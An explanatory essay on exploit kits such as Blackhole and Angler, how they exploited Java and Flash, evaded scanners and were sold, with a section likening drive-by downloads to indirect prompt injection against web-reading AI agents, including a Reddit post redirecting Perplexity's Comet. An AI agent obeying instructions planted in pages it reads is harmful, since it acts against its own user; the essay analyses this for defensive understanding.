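# Exploit kits and the mass exploitation of Java and Flash, with what they suggest about attacks on web-reading AI agents

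## Drive-by downloads, browser plugins and exploit kits

An exploit kit is a package of browser and plugin exploits, with a control panel, that automatically attacks visitors to a web page. Criminals sold or rented the kits to one another. The first kits appeared in 2006, and the trade peaked from about 2010 to 2016. In those years, a person could pick up a password stealer or ransomware by opening an ordinary website, without approving a download. In *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012), Grier, Ballard and colleagues from Google and several universities cited their own earlier work as showing that such attacks had become the largest threat to end users. Most kits relied heavily on bugs in Java and Adobe Flash, which were installed on nearly every PC.

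### Why nearly every PC had Java and Flash

Early browsers could show little besides text and pictures. A plugin was a separate program that ran inside the browser and handled other kinds of content. When a page contained a Flash animation, for example, the browser loaded the Flash plugin, gave it a rectangle of the page and streamed the data to it. The plugin controlled what happened inside that rectangle. Netscape introduced plugins in 1995, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer had an equivalent called ActiveX. As a result, one company's code was processing data from untrusted web pages inside another company's browser.

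Flash, first a Macromedia product and later Adobe's, played animations, games and video. It spread largely by being bundled with other software. By August 1999, according to The Mac Observer (1999), it shipped with Windows 98, Mac OS 8.6, America Online and the current versions of Netscape and Internet Explorer. Video then kept it in wide use. In eWeek's *Adobe AIR, Flash Installations Surge*, Adobe officials claimed that people watched more than 80 percent of the world's online video through Flash. Java, which Oracle acquired in 2010, ran small programs called applets inside web pages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), the US consumer-protection regulator, listed calculators, online games, chatrooms and 3D image viewers among their uses, and said Java was on more than 850 million personal computers.

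The highest published figures come from Adobe's *Flash Player penetration*, which reported a September 2009 survey by the research firm Millward Brown. The survey found Flash on 99 percent of internet-connected PCs in eight rich countries, and Java on 80 percent. Adobe had an interest in reporting a high number, but a separate count was close. A blog post, *RIA plug-in stats*, relayed a count of 1.5 million browsers on 42 websites, with Flash on over 97 percent and Java on just under 75 percent. Only 52 percent had Flash version 10, which suggests that many users didn't keep the plugin current, though an old version number doesn't prove that a bug was unpatched.

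### One bug, many browsers

An exploit is code or data that uses a software bug to make a program do what an attacker wants. An exploit for Java could work against both Internet Explorer and Firefox, because both browsers handed the applet to the same Java installation, whereas an exploit for a bug in Internet Explorer itself did not work against Firefox. When a serious Java bug was disclosed in January 2013, CISA's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, a US government alert, warned that the bug affected any browser using the Java 7 plugin.

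Java exploits could also work across operating systems, because Java was designed to run the same program on all of them. A programmer compiles a Java program once, into an intermediate code, and a "virtual machine" on each kind of computer runs that code. Java ran applets from the web under a component called the Security Manager, which was meant to keep them away from the rest of the machine. *Java 7 fails to restrict access to privileged code* (2013), from the vulnerability-coordination centre CERT/CC, explains how a hostile applet could use one flaw to reach internal parts of Java that should have been off limits, and a second to replace the Security Manager's restrictions with full privileges. The mistake was in Java's own permission rules, so it didn't depend on the operating system underneath. CERT/CC confirmed the bug on Windows, OS X and Linux.

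Kit sellers noticed that Java exploits could work on more than one system. *State of Web Exploit Kits*, a 2012 paper by Jones of HP's security laboratory, describes an advertisement for the Blackhole kit that promised its Java exploits worked on all three systems. Jones ran them in an isolated test environment and found that they did.

### A visit to a hacked news site

Suppose that on 12 January 2013 someone opens a local newspaper's website on a PC with Java 7 Update 10, then the newest release. A few days earlier, an intruder broke into the newspaper's server and added a line of code to its pages. The front page looks normal, but the added line sends the browser through a few intermediate addresses to the kit's landing page. The landing page identifies the visitor's software and chooses an exploit, in this case the Java one just described. The exploit succeeds, and the kit downloads and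 runs its payload, the malware that the kit's customer wants on the machine, perhaps a program that records bank passwords.

The whole sequence is a drive-by download, in which malware gets onto a computer because its browser loaded a page, without the user approving a download. MITRE's *Drive-by Compromise*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists much the same steps. The newspaper reader did nothing that a careful person would have avoided.

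Java exploits could work across operating systems, but the payload they delivered was an ordinary program that had to suit the victim's system. Criminals mostly wrote payloads for Windows. Symantec's *2016 Internet Security Threat Report* (2016) found that the leading kit of 2015 mainly targeted Windows and did not appear to target Mac OS X at all.

On 12 January, no update would have protected the reader. The bug had become public on the 10th and attackers were already using it, reportedly through exploit kits. Oracle had not yet released its fix, Update 11, which was available by the 14th. Until then the bug was a zero-day, meaning one that attackers use before the maker has released a fix. By the middle of February, the same visit would have exposed the PC to this exploit only if its owner hadn't installed the update. The attacker would then have been relying on the patch gap, the time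 between the release of a fix and its installation on users' machines.

Exploit kits relied mainly on bugs for which a patch existed but which many users had not yet installed. Jones found that kit developers rarely used zero-days, because finding or buying them cost more than it earned while older exploits still worked. He also stressed that kits could not exploit a bug the user had patched. Releasing a patch could even help attackers. According to the FTC, they studied each of Oracle's security updates to identify the flaws in earlier versions, then built exploits against people who still had those versions.

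A kit's customer needed to understand almost none of this. The package that Jones describes contained the exploits, a database and a control panel. In the control panel, the customer could choose among exploits, block unwanted internet addresses and read statistics on the results. Makers released numbered versions and updates, like a normal software company.

### The main kits, 2006 to 2017

*Exploit Kit*, a reference page by the security company Trend Micro, lists MPack and WebAttacker as the first kits, both from 2006. Five more followed in 2007, including IcePack, NeoSploit and Phoenix. Jones found Phoenix still active in 2012, and its various versions exploited bugs dating back to a 2006 flaw in Internet Explorer. Grier and colleagues named Eleonore, Phoenix and Blackhole as the popular kits of their day.

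Blackhole appeared in late 2010. Its use seems to have taken off after a free version came out around May 2011, and that year attackers used it against visitors to the websites of MySQL and the US Postal Service. Of the 14 bugs Jones lists for Blackhole, nine were in Java, three in Adobe's PDF reader and two in Microsoft software. Blackhole was the leading kit until late 2013, when Russian police arrested its author and its use fell sharply. It still made Symantec's top five for 2014, so copies evidently stayed in use after the business ended.

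Angler, first seen in 2013, took over. It was not in Symantec's top five for 2014 but led the list for 2015, with 23 percent of the exploit-kit attacks that Symantec recorded. Angler relied mostly on Flash, made its operators and their customers a great deal of money from ransomware, and vanished in mid-2016 after arrests in Russia. Neutrino, which dated from 2012, competed with RIG, Magnitude and Sundown for Angler's former customers in a shrinking market, and went quiet in April 2017. Exploit kits never quite died out, and in March 2026 researchers disclosed Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones.

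Counts of exploit kits vary by source. Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits* describes steady growth from 2006 to 2013, a marked dip in 2014, and then 70 kits in circulation that used more than a hundred bugs. *New Kit, Same Player*, from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, analysed more than 141 kits for the year to November 2016. Neither count is a good guide to how many people were attacked, since a few kits accounted for much of the activity and many were probably obscure.

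### A known-weak feature class

Oracle fixed the Java bug of January 2013 within days of its disclosure. CERT/CC still told people to disable Java in their browsers unless they absolutely needed it, "even after updating to 7u11". CISA's alert explained that people were likely to discover new Java vulnerabilities. The advice makes sense if the problem was allowing Java in the browser at all, rather than one bug.

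Java's patch history supported the forecast. In August 2012, US-CERT's *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, an earlier alert with the same title, covered another way around the same permission system. Update 7 fixed that flaw, amid reports that other vulnerabilities remained. After Update 11 in January, the security firm Immunity said that Oracle had repaired only one of the two flaws. Update 13 followed in February to address a further batch of bugs, and CERT/CC noted reports that attackers were already exploiting at least one of them. Update 17 then addressed another bug that CERT/CC listed as reportedly under attack, and CERT/CC repeated its advice to disable Java even after updating.

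Java in the browser can be called a known-weak feature class. Each bug in such a feature is fixable, but new ones keep appearing, and the feature stays on by default for people who may hardly use it. Patching one bug does little to change the odds of another appearing next month. Changing those odds requires limiting the feature or turning it off.

Flash also fits this description, and did so for longer. Microsoft (2016) tracked which kinds of object its software detected on malicious web pages. Java applets made up almost half of detections in some quarters of 2014 but a negligible share by the end of 2015, after Oracle and Microsoft had restricted what applets could do. Flash objects replaced them, making up between 93.3 and 99.2 percent of detections in each quarter of 2015. These shares show attackers moving to the other widely installed plugin, but not whether the total number of attacks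 rose or fell.

New Flash bugs were always plentiful. HotHardware's *Adobe Flash Finished 2015 With Over 300 Exploits Discovered* counted 316 bugs (not exploits, as the title says) found and fixed that year, about six a week. That count is weak evidence, since it partly reflects how hard researchers were looking, and most of the 316 probably never appeared in a kit. Symantec's count of Flash zero-days is better evidence, with five in 2013, 12 in 2014 and ten in 2015. The most useful evidence is Recorded Future's ranking of the bugs most strongly linked to exploit kits. Flash accounted for six of the top ten in the year to November 2016, and none of the ten had been in the previous year's top ten. Kits could therefore replace all their leading bugs within a year and still draw most of the new ones from Flash.

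Every large program keeps having new bugs, and exploit kits used plenty of them in Internet Explorer. But people need a browser to use the web, and by 2013 many could have lost the Java plugin without noticing. Flash was harder to give up while so much online video depended on it, which probably helps explain why it stayed exposed for longer.

### Web-reading agents and indirect prompt injection

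A web-reading agent is an AI system that loads web pages and can act for a user, for example by clicking, sending or buying. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser maker Brave, contrasts asking an assistant to summarise a page about London flights with telling it to book a flight. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content and has no right to direct the agent, but the agent may follow the planted text anyway. Brave's team found a clear case in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, Comet passed page text to its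 language model without separating it from the user's request, so a Reddit post could redirect Comet.

People compare this with drive-by downloads because in both cases loading a hostile page can be enough. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the same name as MITRE's older entry for browsers, *Drive-by Compromise*, and its entry covers an agent that fetches a web page containing a prompt injection. The ways in are also much the same. The browser entry lists hacked sites, malicious advertisements, forum posts and comments, and *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that agents also take in comments, forum posts and ads when they read a page. But an exploit needs a bug in particular software, whereas an injection can be a sentence of ordinary English that the model may or may not follow. *IPI-proxy* (2026) calls injection a class of attack that classical software does not have.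 A list of trusted sites would not have protected the newspaper's reader, and the same paper notes that restricting an agent to approved sites doesn't stop injection either, because anyone who can write a comment on an approved site can plant instructions there.

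## How a kit infected a visiting computer

The newspaper reader's browser went through several other computers before any exploit ran. Much of what researchers know about those computers comes from the server code of Blackhole version 1.0.2, which leaked onto underground forums in May 2011. In *Inside a Black Hole* (2012), Szappanos, who worked for the security company Sophos, decoded enough of the code to follow what the server did. His sequel, *Part 2* (2012), compared it with live attacks collected from October 2011 to September 2012. The kit had gone through several versions by then, but its general operation had changed little.

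### From an ordinary page to the kit

An attack began when something made the browser request an address the attacker had chosen. For Blackhole this was often a line added to a hacked site, as at the newspaper, and attackers reportedly got in with stolen passwords for uploading files. It could also be a link in an email, and the emails Szappanos collected imitated notices from the US tax authority, UPS, Amazon and similar senders. Attackers also used malvertising, online advertising that sends visitors of ordinary sites to an attack, so that they didn't have to break into the sites. Biasini (2015), in *Threat Spotlight*, a report from Cisco's research group Talos, found adverts that led to Angler on hundreds of major news, property and popular-culture sites.

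A Blackhole campaign typically started with a few dozen to a few hundred pages planted on hacked sites. Each page showed a "please wait" message while it loaded three to five small scripts from other sites, all of which redirected the browser to the same landing page. The extra hops made the attack harder to trace, and the duplicate scripts presumably kept it working after one site's owner had cleaned up. The landing page's address contained an identifier for the campaign. One identifier appeared repeatedly from the end of January to early April 2012, when the kit's server names could change daily.

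This step failed if security software recognised an address and blocked it. Blackhole 1.x addresses were fairly easy to recognise because every landing page's address had the same structure, but version 2.0, released in September 2012, randomised that structure. Blocking the sites that sent visitors to the landing pages was harder. In July 2015 Talos counted more than 15,000 sites that led people to Angler, and 99.8 percent of them did so fewer than ten times. A site had probably stopped sending visitors to Angler by the time it reached a blocklist.

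### Turning away unwanted visitors

An ordinary web request includes the visitor's internet address (which gives a rough location), a description of the browser and operating system, the preferred language, and usually the page the visitor came from (the referrer). Depending on these details, the kit's server either attacked or returned something harmless.

In *PExy*, De Maio, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) examined the source code of more than 50 kits from 37 families. Many kits returned a benign page to visitors from the wrong country, visitors whose software had no bug the kit could exploit, and addresses belonging to known security laboratories. Some also rejected requests with no referrer, because a missing referrer can be a sign that an automated scanner opened the address directly.

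Blackhole 2.0 extended this filtering. According to LevelBlue's *Blackhole Exploit Kit v2*, it came with a list of 132,220 addresses of suspected crawlers, which the operator could block, and a list of 2,147 nodes of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses and that researchers liked to use for this work. Once a campaign was over, the operator could also turn on a "recording mode". Nobody had a reason to visit by then, so the kit treated any visitor as a security company and reported the address to Blackhole's author, who passed it on to the other customers to improve their filters.

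Kits also limited repeat visits. Jones found that Phoenix served its exploit page only once to each internet address, and Blackhole adopted the same rule in version 2.0. A Chinese kit called Yang Pack tracked visitors with browser cookies instead. An analyst who reloaded the page to study it received no exploit. The address rule must also have spared some potential victims, because people in an office or a household often share one public address, and the kit would have attacked only the first of them to visit.

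The filter could wrongly reject a vulnerable person or admit a researcher who then reported the server. Operators seem to have worried more about admitting researchers. One Angler server that Talos examined refused all connections from almost five million IP addresses, in 75 consecutive blocks of 65,536.

### The landing page and the choice of exploit

A visitor who passed the filter received the landing page. Jones describes Blackhole's landing page as having two stages. The first page opened a frame with another "please wait" message, and the frame loaded a second page containing the exploits. Blackhole used PluginDetect, a script library that was free to download, to read the versions of the operating system, browser, Java, Flash and Adobe Reader. The browser's request identified the browser but didn't include plugin versions, which Blackhole needed because most of its exploits attacked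 plugins.

The kit chose its exploits partly on the server and partly in the browser. Before sending the page, the server checked the operator's rules, which could differ by operating system, browser and country. It then assembled the page from ready-made functions, one per exploit or group of exploits, that ran in a fixed order. If the operator had switched an exploit off, the server inserted an empty function that only called the next one. In the browser, the page used the plugin versions to make the final choice. For instance, it requested one malicious PDF if Adobe Reader was older than version 8 and a different one for versions 8 to 9.3. The last function redirected the browser to a harmless page.

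Blackhole's main Java exploit was separate from this chain and didn't need JavaScript (a different language from Java), so turning JavaScript off would not have protected someone with an old copy of Java.

Operators didn't use the rules much at first. The leaked copy from 2010 supported them but contained only one, which gave every visitor the same exploits. In September 2012 Szappanos probed a newer server while posing as many different browsers and systems, and the exploits it served varied a good deal between them.

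An exploit could fail on patched software, or it could crash the browser, which wasted the visit and might alert the user. Softpedia's *BlackHole Exploit Kit 2.0 Made Available, Price Remains Same* reported that the new version dropped some old exploits because of such crashes.

Luck seems to have had little effect on whether an exploit worked. In *MalwareLab*, Allodi, Kotov and Massacci attacked test machines with leaked kits, using about 40 vulnerable set-ups for each version of Windows XP. They expected the state of the browser's memory to affect the outcome, so they loaded a random number of web pages before each attack. This made no difference, and each exploit either always worked or never did. If this holds generally, a kit that infected a tenth of its visitors was infecting nearly all of those with the right old software and nobody else, rather than having a one-in-ten chance on each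 machine. The mix of visitors therefore mattered more than the number of attempts. The test is weaker evidence for later versions of Windows, which had better defences against attacks on memory, though those defences had no effect on the Java exploits.

### The payload and the statistics panel

A successful exploit ran a small piece of code that requested the payload from the kit's server. In Blackhole, this request contained one identifier for the payload and another for the exploit that had succeeded. Only the payload identifier affected which file the server returned. The file was a Windows program with an ordinary name such as readme.exe or calc.exe. Later versions could deliver several payloads after a single exploit. Antivirus software could still stop the attack at this stage by recognising the program, so operators changed their payloads frequently.

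The server used the second identifier for its records. It had already logged the visitor's address when it sent the landing page, and it now marked that entry as a success and noted which exploit had worked.

Krebs on Security (2010) published screenshots of the operator's panel from a working Eleonore kit connected to several adult websites. For each version of each browser, the panel showed the number of visitors ("traffic"), successful attacks ("loads") and the success rate. It also counted successes by exploit. A bundle of Adobe Reader exploits had the most, followed by a Java exploit, and some of the most successful exploits attacked bugs that had been patched long before.

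An operator could use these numbers to keep the exploits that worked and switch off the rest. A high-profile new exploit was not necessarily worth having. In mid-2012 Blackhole's author added one for a recently disclosed Microsoft bug, copying it almost exactly from code already posted on a Chinese website. Szappanos found it switched on in only a handful of cases, and thought the author had added it mostly to show how fast he could react. It isn't clear whether operators had tried it and seen poor results or had never tried it.

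The panel was at least as useful for judging traffic. Eleonore's database counted the visitors each seller supplied, as Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues found in *EKHUNTER*. If two sellers each sent 10,000 visitors, and the panel showed 1,200 loads from one and 150 from the other, the operator would know whom to buy from next time, even without knowing why the first group was easier to infect. Blackhole, Fragus and Tornado also let an operator run several campaigns at once from the same kit, for example one payload for Americans and another for Russians.

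These statistics could overstate the number of infections. Blackhole counted a success when the exploit's code requested the payload, so it would have counted a machine even if antivirus software then deleted the program. Allodi and colleagues ignored the kits' own panels, partly because developers had a reason to exaggerate. They used a harmless program of their own as the payload and counted an infection only if it ran and reported back.

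Java was far ahead of every other type of exploit in the figures on all the Blackhole panels Szappanos had seen. He suspected that the figures were distorted, either because the server tried Java first, because the other exploits crashed before they could finish, or because the kit ignored every download after the first. He checked the code and ruled out all three, and concluded that people hadn't installed their Java updates.

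### Hiding the attack from scanners

Security products looked for known pieces of attack code in web pages, so kits disguised theirs. Blackhole's outer page contained what looked like a block of meaningless text. A short script split the text into numbers, did some arithmetic on each, turned the results into letters and ran the resulting program. Jones found that Blackhole's developer changed this scheme fairly regularly, each time just enough to get past current detection. One change was to use numbers with decimal points.

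The disguise around a kit's code was easier to change than the code itself. In *Kizzle*, Stock, Livshits and Zorn found that the code kits delivered varied greatly on the surface but much less once unpacked, because kit developers reused their own work from one version to the next. They built a detector based on this similarity. This reuse probably also explains why the developers of Blackhole 2.0 kept much the same disguise as in the previous version and focused on keeping researchers from getting the page. The kit gave each visitor individual links to the exploit files, which expired after a short time.

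Kits also kept changing their addresses. From mid-2012, Blackhole could use the time and a list of colours to generate a new domain name every 12 hours. Researchers had beaten similar schemes in other malware by working out the names in advance, but each copy of Blackhole used a slightly different formula, so solving one didn't help against the others. Version 2.0 could also submit its address to underground services that checked it against antivirus products, and move to a new domain once a set number of products had flagged it. Angler changed the format of its addresses several times in July 2015, eventually making them look like those of ordinary discussion forum pages. Talos collected almost 3,000 different exploit files that month. Only 6 percent of them had reached VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, and usually fewer than ten products recognised those.

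The version of Nuclear Pack that appeared in early 2012 did not unpack its exploits until the visitor moved the mouse. A person does this almost at once, but few of the automated browsers that researchers used to scan the web could imitate it. Those that couldn't would load the page without detecting the attack.

A scanner that visited a page once, with one browser, received at most one set of exploits and quite possibly a harmless page, so counts of malicious pages based on ordinary scanning are likely to be too low. De Maio and colleagues built a tool that worked out from a kit's source code which requests would make it deliver all its exploits, and found 279, including variants. Triggering them required posing as up to 25 different browsers, ideally from a different internet address each time.

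### Angler's disposable servers

A complaint to the hosting company could get a kit's server shut down, so Angler's operators kept the kit off the servers that victims could see. Talos learned how they did this from Limestone Networks, a company that hosted a large share of Angler's servers and gave Talos copies of the machines and recordings of their network traffic.

The machines were proxies. Each was a basic Linux computer running nginx, a common web server program, set to forward every visitor's request to a second computer, the exploit server, which ran the kit. The exploit server sent the landing page back through the proxy, so neither the victim nor anyone investigating the attack connected to it directly. One exploit server could supply many proxies.

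A third computer, the health server, regularly checked that the proxies were still responding, fetched their visitor logs and then erased the originals. Talos saw one health server monitor 147 proxies over a month. It regularly sent about 12 megabytes of data to another machine, which Talos took to be a master server that collected the results.

Removing a proxy therefore did the operators little harm. It didn't hold the kit, and its logs were erased, so anyone who seized it would find few records. The average proxy was in use for only about a day. When one attracted attention, the operators moved to the next, often at the neighbouring internet address. Replacements cost them almost nothing because they paid with stolen credit cards. Limestone described an account that bought 815 servers in one week, and estimated its own losses at roughly $10,000 a month, mostly from reversed card payments.

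The design had weak points. Two hosting companies, Limestone and Hetzner, accounted for almost 75 percent of the Angler traffic that Talos saw that July, so one cooperative host could disrupt Angler more than many individual complaints could. Limestone cooperated, and Angler stopped using it. The proxies also had to keep communicating with the exploit and health servers. Talos published rules for recognising that traffic, which would let network companies along the route cut off many proxies at once.

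### How much skill the trade needed

Kit customers needed little technical knowledge, and writing a kit may not have required much more. In *Anatomy of Exploit Kits*, Kotov and Massacci examined the source code of more than 30 kits and found that they exploited very few bugs, and did so in a rather unsophisticated way. Many kits shared code and some were nearly identical, so kit writers had evidently copied one another or sold the same work twice.

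The kits were often insecure themselves. In 2015 Eshete and colleagues studied how easily an investigator with legal authority could break into one. They collected the server code of 30 kits over two years and ran three automated tools on it, which reported more than 180 vulnerabilities in 16 of the kits. Most allowed SQL injection, already one of the best-known web programming mistakes, in which a server lets a visitor's text become part of a database command. Some kits had the administrator's name and password in the code. The researchers suggest that developers didn't check inputs because they expected the kit's owner to be the only user.

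Two programs account for much of the total. SpyEye, better known as a banking malware toolkit than as an exploit kit, had 77 of the vulnerabilities, and Luckysploit had 31. Blackhole had only one, but the tools couldn't analyse disguised code, so that count is weak evidence of how secure it was.

Eshete and colleagues then produced ten working exploits against six kits and tested them on their own copies of the kits. One would have let an outsider delete the records of victims, and another made the kit email its database to an address of the investigator's choice. The system generated its own inputs for SQL injection and missing access checks, but the researchers supplied the inputs for other kinds of flaw by hand, so the paper slightly overstates the automation when it describes the exploits as automatically synthesized. According to the paper's list, full automation worked against three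 of the six kits (Eleonore, Fragus and ExploitKit).

Operators could be just as careless. The Blackhole leak probably happened because someone guessed the administrator's password on a live server and copied the files. Szappanos recovered that password from the leaked code in about 310 milliseconds, and says it was about as weak as "12345".

The exploit kit trade seems to have needed a few people who could write reliable exploits, some reasonably competent web programmers, and many more customers who could upload a file and read a table. The kits were generally sloppy except for their exploits. Allodi and colleagues called these well engineered, though kit authors often took them from public sources.

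I expect this evidence understates the skill at the top of the market, since researchers could mostly study only the kits that had leaked. Angler, whose servers were skillfully designed, is not among the 30 kits that Eshete and colleagues examined. Blackhole's author was also more careful than most. He encrypted his code and locked the leaked copy to a list of 28 approved servers, whereas only nine of the 55 kits in Szappanos's collection had any encryption.

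## How exploits, visitors and infections were bought and sold

A customer who could only upload a file and read a table still needed exploits, visitors to use them on, and malware worth installing. By 2012, they could buy all three from other people.

### Who sold what to whom

An exploit writer turned a bug in software such as Java into a working attack and sold the code. A kit author collected exploits, some bought and many copied, and packaged them with a landing page and a control panel. Traffic sellers supplied the visitors. The malware owner provided the program to install and made money from the infected machines, for example by stealing bank passwords. An owner who didn't want to deal with kits or visitors could pay a pay-per-install broker to put the program on a chosen number of machines.

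A website owner could have supplied visitors to an exploit kit without knowing what an exploit was. Grier and colleagues describe Traffbiz, a Russian service that gave website owners a few lines of code to load a banner picture. Visitors from outside Russia saw an ordinary banner, while Russian visitors' browsers went through several redirects to a Blackhole server. Another service, SellMeYourTraffic, offered to buy any visitors, including people who had clicked by accident, and didn't say what it would do with them.

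Brokers divided the work further. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four broker services between August 2010 and February 2011, using programs that imitated the brokers' own software, and collected over a million malware files. A broker gave each affiliate (a person who did the infecting) a small downloader program containing that affiliate's identifier. The affiliate, who didn't need any malware of their own, could get the downloader onto machines with an exploit kit, with pirated software or by tricking people. The broker credited the affiliate only after the downloader had fetched the clients' malware, run it and reported back. The clients didn't need to know how the machines had been infected.

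Caballero and colleagues saw brokers put several clients' programs on the same computer, and a client had no good way to check whether it had exclusive use of a machine. Affiliates earned more by selling one machine to several brokers, but each extra program made the owner more likely to notice and clean the machine, and everyone who had already paid for it would then lose it. Some affiliates apparently also bought installs from rival brokers, or even from the broker they were selling to, to resell at a profit.

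The bigger kits had staff. Group-IB, a Russian security company that helped police investigate Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, traced separate people who handled exploit development, servers and customers. Paunch also supported a service that hid malware from antivirus programs for $50 a month. Customers could eventually rent the malware too. Check Point's *The Unbearable Lightness of Operating Web-Based Attacks*, a report on the Sundown kit after the larger kits had closed in 2016, found that most of Sundown's payloads were rented malware, including ransomware.

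### Licences, rented servers and bought installs

Sellers of the early kits charged a one-off fee for the software. According to Grier and colleagues, a single-domain Phoenix licence cost $400 in November 2009, and versions current when they wrote in 2012 started at $2,200. Blackhole's licences ran for a fixed period. Softpedia, relaying research by the security company Zscaler, listed prices of $1,500 for a year, $700 for six months and $700 for three months. One of the $700 figures is presumably a mistake, probably the six-month one, since Group-IB also gives $700 for three months.

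Licence buyers had to find their own server. Blackhole also offered a rented server with the kit already installed, and its author took care of hosting, domain names and new exploits. The published rents disagree:

- Grier and colleagues give $50 for an hour and $500 for a month, and say they can't explain why the range is so narrow.
- SiliconANGLE (2013), citing Computerworld, gives $200 a week.
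- Krebs on Security (2013) gives $500 to $700 a month.
- Group-IB gives $500 a month on the seller's server.

Most of this disagreement may come from copying errors. If the $50 bought a day rather than an hour, then $50 a day, $200 a week and $500 a month would make an ordinary price list. The $700 a month looks like the price of the three-month licence, listed under the wrong heading. If so, a customer with their own server paid about $233 a month, less than half the $500 monthly rent.

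A malware owner who bought installs paid only for successful infections. Brokers charged $100 to $180 per thousand machines in the most popular countries, often the US and UK, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, which were mostly in Asia. A licence holder took the risk that the exploits would go out of date or that the visitors would be worthless. Renting a kit passed the risk of outdated exploits to its author, and buying installs passed both risks to the broker and its affiliates.

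Zero-day exploits were in a different price range. In August 2012 someone leaked a reliable exploit for an unpatched Java bug, and Paunch told Krebs on Security (2012) that it would have fetched at least $100,000 in a private sale. As a seller, he presumably knew the prices, but he was also talking up his goods. A reader, Georg Wicherski, commented under the article that he doubted any sane person would pay that much, and joked about buying one for $10,000 and reselling it.

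Paunch's associates did at least advertise budgets of that size. An exploit buyer who worked with him as "J.P. Morgan" announced a budget of $100,000 for new exploits, and later one of $200,000. The exploits he bought went into a second kit, Cool, which cost $10,000 a month. SiliconANGLE seems to have mistaken this for Blackhole's price. The separate kit helps reconcile these budgets with Jones's finding that kit developers rarely used zero-days, because Paunch kept the expensive exploits for a few customers who could pay for them and gave everyone else the old ones. After Paunch's arrest in October 2013, J.P. Morgan announced a budget of $450,000 for exploits for a new kit.

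Group-IB put Paunch's income at $50,000 a month from more than 1,000 customers. If all of them had been paying full rent at once, he would have made $500,000 a month. Group-IB also mentions over 1,000 clients and partners among his messaging contacts, so the customer count may include everyone he had dealt with in three years.

### What one infection cost

Suppose a customer rents a kit and buys visitors for it. Let t be the price of a thousand visits, s the share of all visits that end in an infection, r the monthly rent and N the number of visits a month. The average cost of an infection is then

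C = t/(1000s) + r/(Ns)

The first term is the cost of the visitors and the second is the rent, each divided by the number of machines infected. Traffbiz paid website owners $1.60 per thousand Russian visits, and SellMeYourTraffic paid $0.80 to $3.00. With t = $1.60, r = $500 and an illustrative N of 100,000, an infection costs about $0.07 if s is 10 percent and about $0.66 if s is 1 percent.

In this formula, s is the share of all visits that end in infection, whereas an infection rate is the share of only those visitors who were served an exploit. If a kit infects 10 percent of the people it attacks but turns away half of its visitors, s is 5 percent and the cost doubles to about $0.13.

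At 100,000 visits, rent makes up three quarters of the cost, so the cost per infection depends heavily on volume. With s at 10 percent, a customer with a million visits a month would pay about $0.02 per infection, and one with 10,000 visits about $0.52. The second customer would pay much less by buying installs in the US at $0.10 to $0.18 each. For a customer with 100,000 visits, renting is cheaper than buying those installs only if s is above roughly 4 to 7 percent, depending on the price of the install. Check Point published infection rates for two later kits, 4.56 percent for Sundown and 9.95 percent for Nuclear. Sundown's rate is inside that range and Nuclear's is above it, though these may not be shares of all visits.

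This comparison understates the cost of renting, because American visitors probably cost more than Russian ones and $1.60 is what a middleman paid, not what it charged. In the countries where installs were cheapest, renting made no sense at these prices. Even with s at 10 percent, the visitors alone would cost $0.016 per infection, twice what a broker charged for a finished install. The brokers' affiliates there must have had much cheaper visitors or another way of infecting people.

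The formula also suggests why a kit author might pay for an exploit that no single customer could afford. A Blackhole panel that included the leaked Java exploit showed a success rate of 21 percent, which Krebs on Security called roughly double the normal rate. If s rose from 10 to 21 percent, a customer with 100,000 visits a month would gain 11,000 infections, worth $1,100 to $1,980 at American install prices. The gains of about 50 to 90 such customers would cover a $100,000 exploit in one month. Paunch could plausibly have found that many, but he would have had to recover the money before too many people patched.

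### Inside a Russian exploit market

Most of these prices come from advertisements and interviews that each give only a few. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) provides a longer record, from July 2010 to April 2017. Allodi spent about six months building a false identity on Russian hacking forums to gain admission to one he calls RuMarket, where members could read the whole history of advertisements, prices and discussions. He took no part in trading and talked only about subjects other than hacking.

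RuMarket's rules made trade between anonymous criminals workable. Most sellers used the forum's escrow service. Administrators punished people who cheated, and they stopped one member from selling a Windows exploit for $3,000 because the attack code was about to become public. Sellers usually identified their exploits by the bug's public catalogue number, which let buyers check that the bug could do what the seller claimed.

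Allodi searched for those numbers and left out sellers the forum had banned or reported as cheats. He found 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 different bugs. Six were exploit kits, six were malware with an exploit built in, and 26 were exploits sold on their own.

| Package | Price range | Median price | Average number of exploits | Median age of bug at first sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit (about three weeks' rent) | $150–$2,000 | $400 | 6.8 | 294 days |
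| Malware with exploit | $420–$4,000 | $1,250 | 1.5 | 185 days (one exploit) |
| Exploit on its own | $100–$8,000 | $3,000 | 1.5 | 75 days |

A kit customer paid much less and got more exploits, but older ones. Kit rents fell over the period, while packages of malware with an exploit became more expensive. Both trends are shaky because there were only six packages of each kind.

Among the exploits sold on their own, the median price was $4,000 for Microsoft Office, $150 for Flash and $25 for Java. There were only five Java exploits, four sold in one bundle at $25 each and one priced at $5,000. The study also found that Java exploits lost about 1.4 percent of their price for every 1 percent increase in age, while Adobe and Microsoft exploits lost almost nothing. I wouldn't rely much on this difference, because there were so few Java exploits and most of them came from that one bundle.

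New exploits arrived slowly, with a median gap of 175 days between one new exploit and the next for the same company's software. A quarter of the gaps were longer than 401 days. Allodi also found that the time from a bug's disclosure to the first sale of an exploit shrank by about 30 percent a year. Some of that decline is probably due to where the data begin, because a kit advertised in 2010 or 2011 could include exploits for bugs from 2006, and these counted as new to the market on the day of the advertisement.

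He suggests that sellers tried out exploits individually and that kit authors then picked the most reliable. His list of resold exploits gives this idea little support. Four bugs appeared first in an exploit sold on its own and later in a kit, but five appeared in a kit first.

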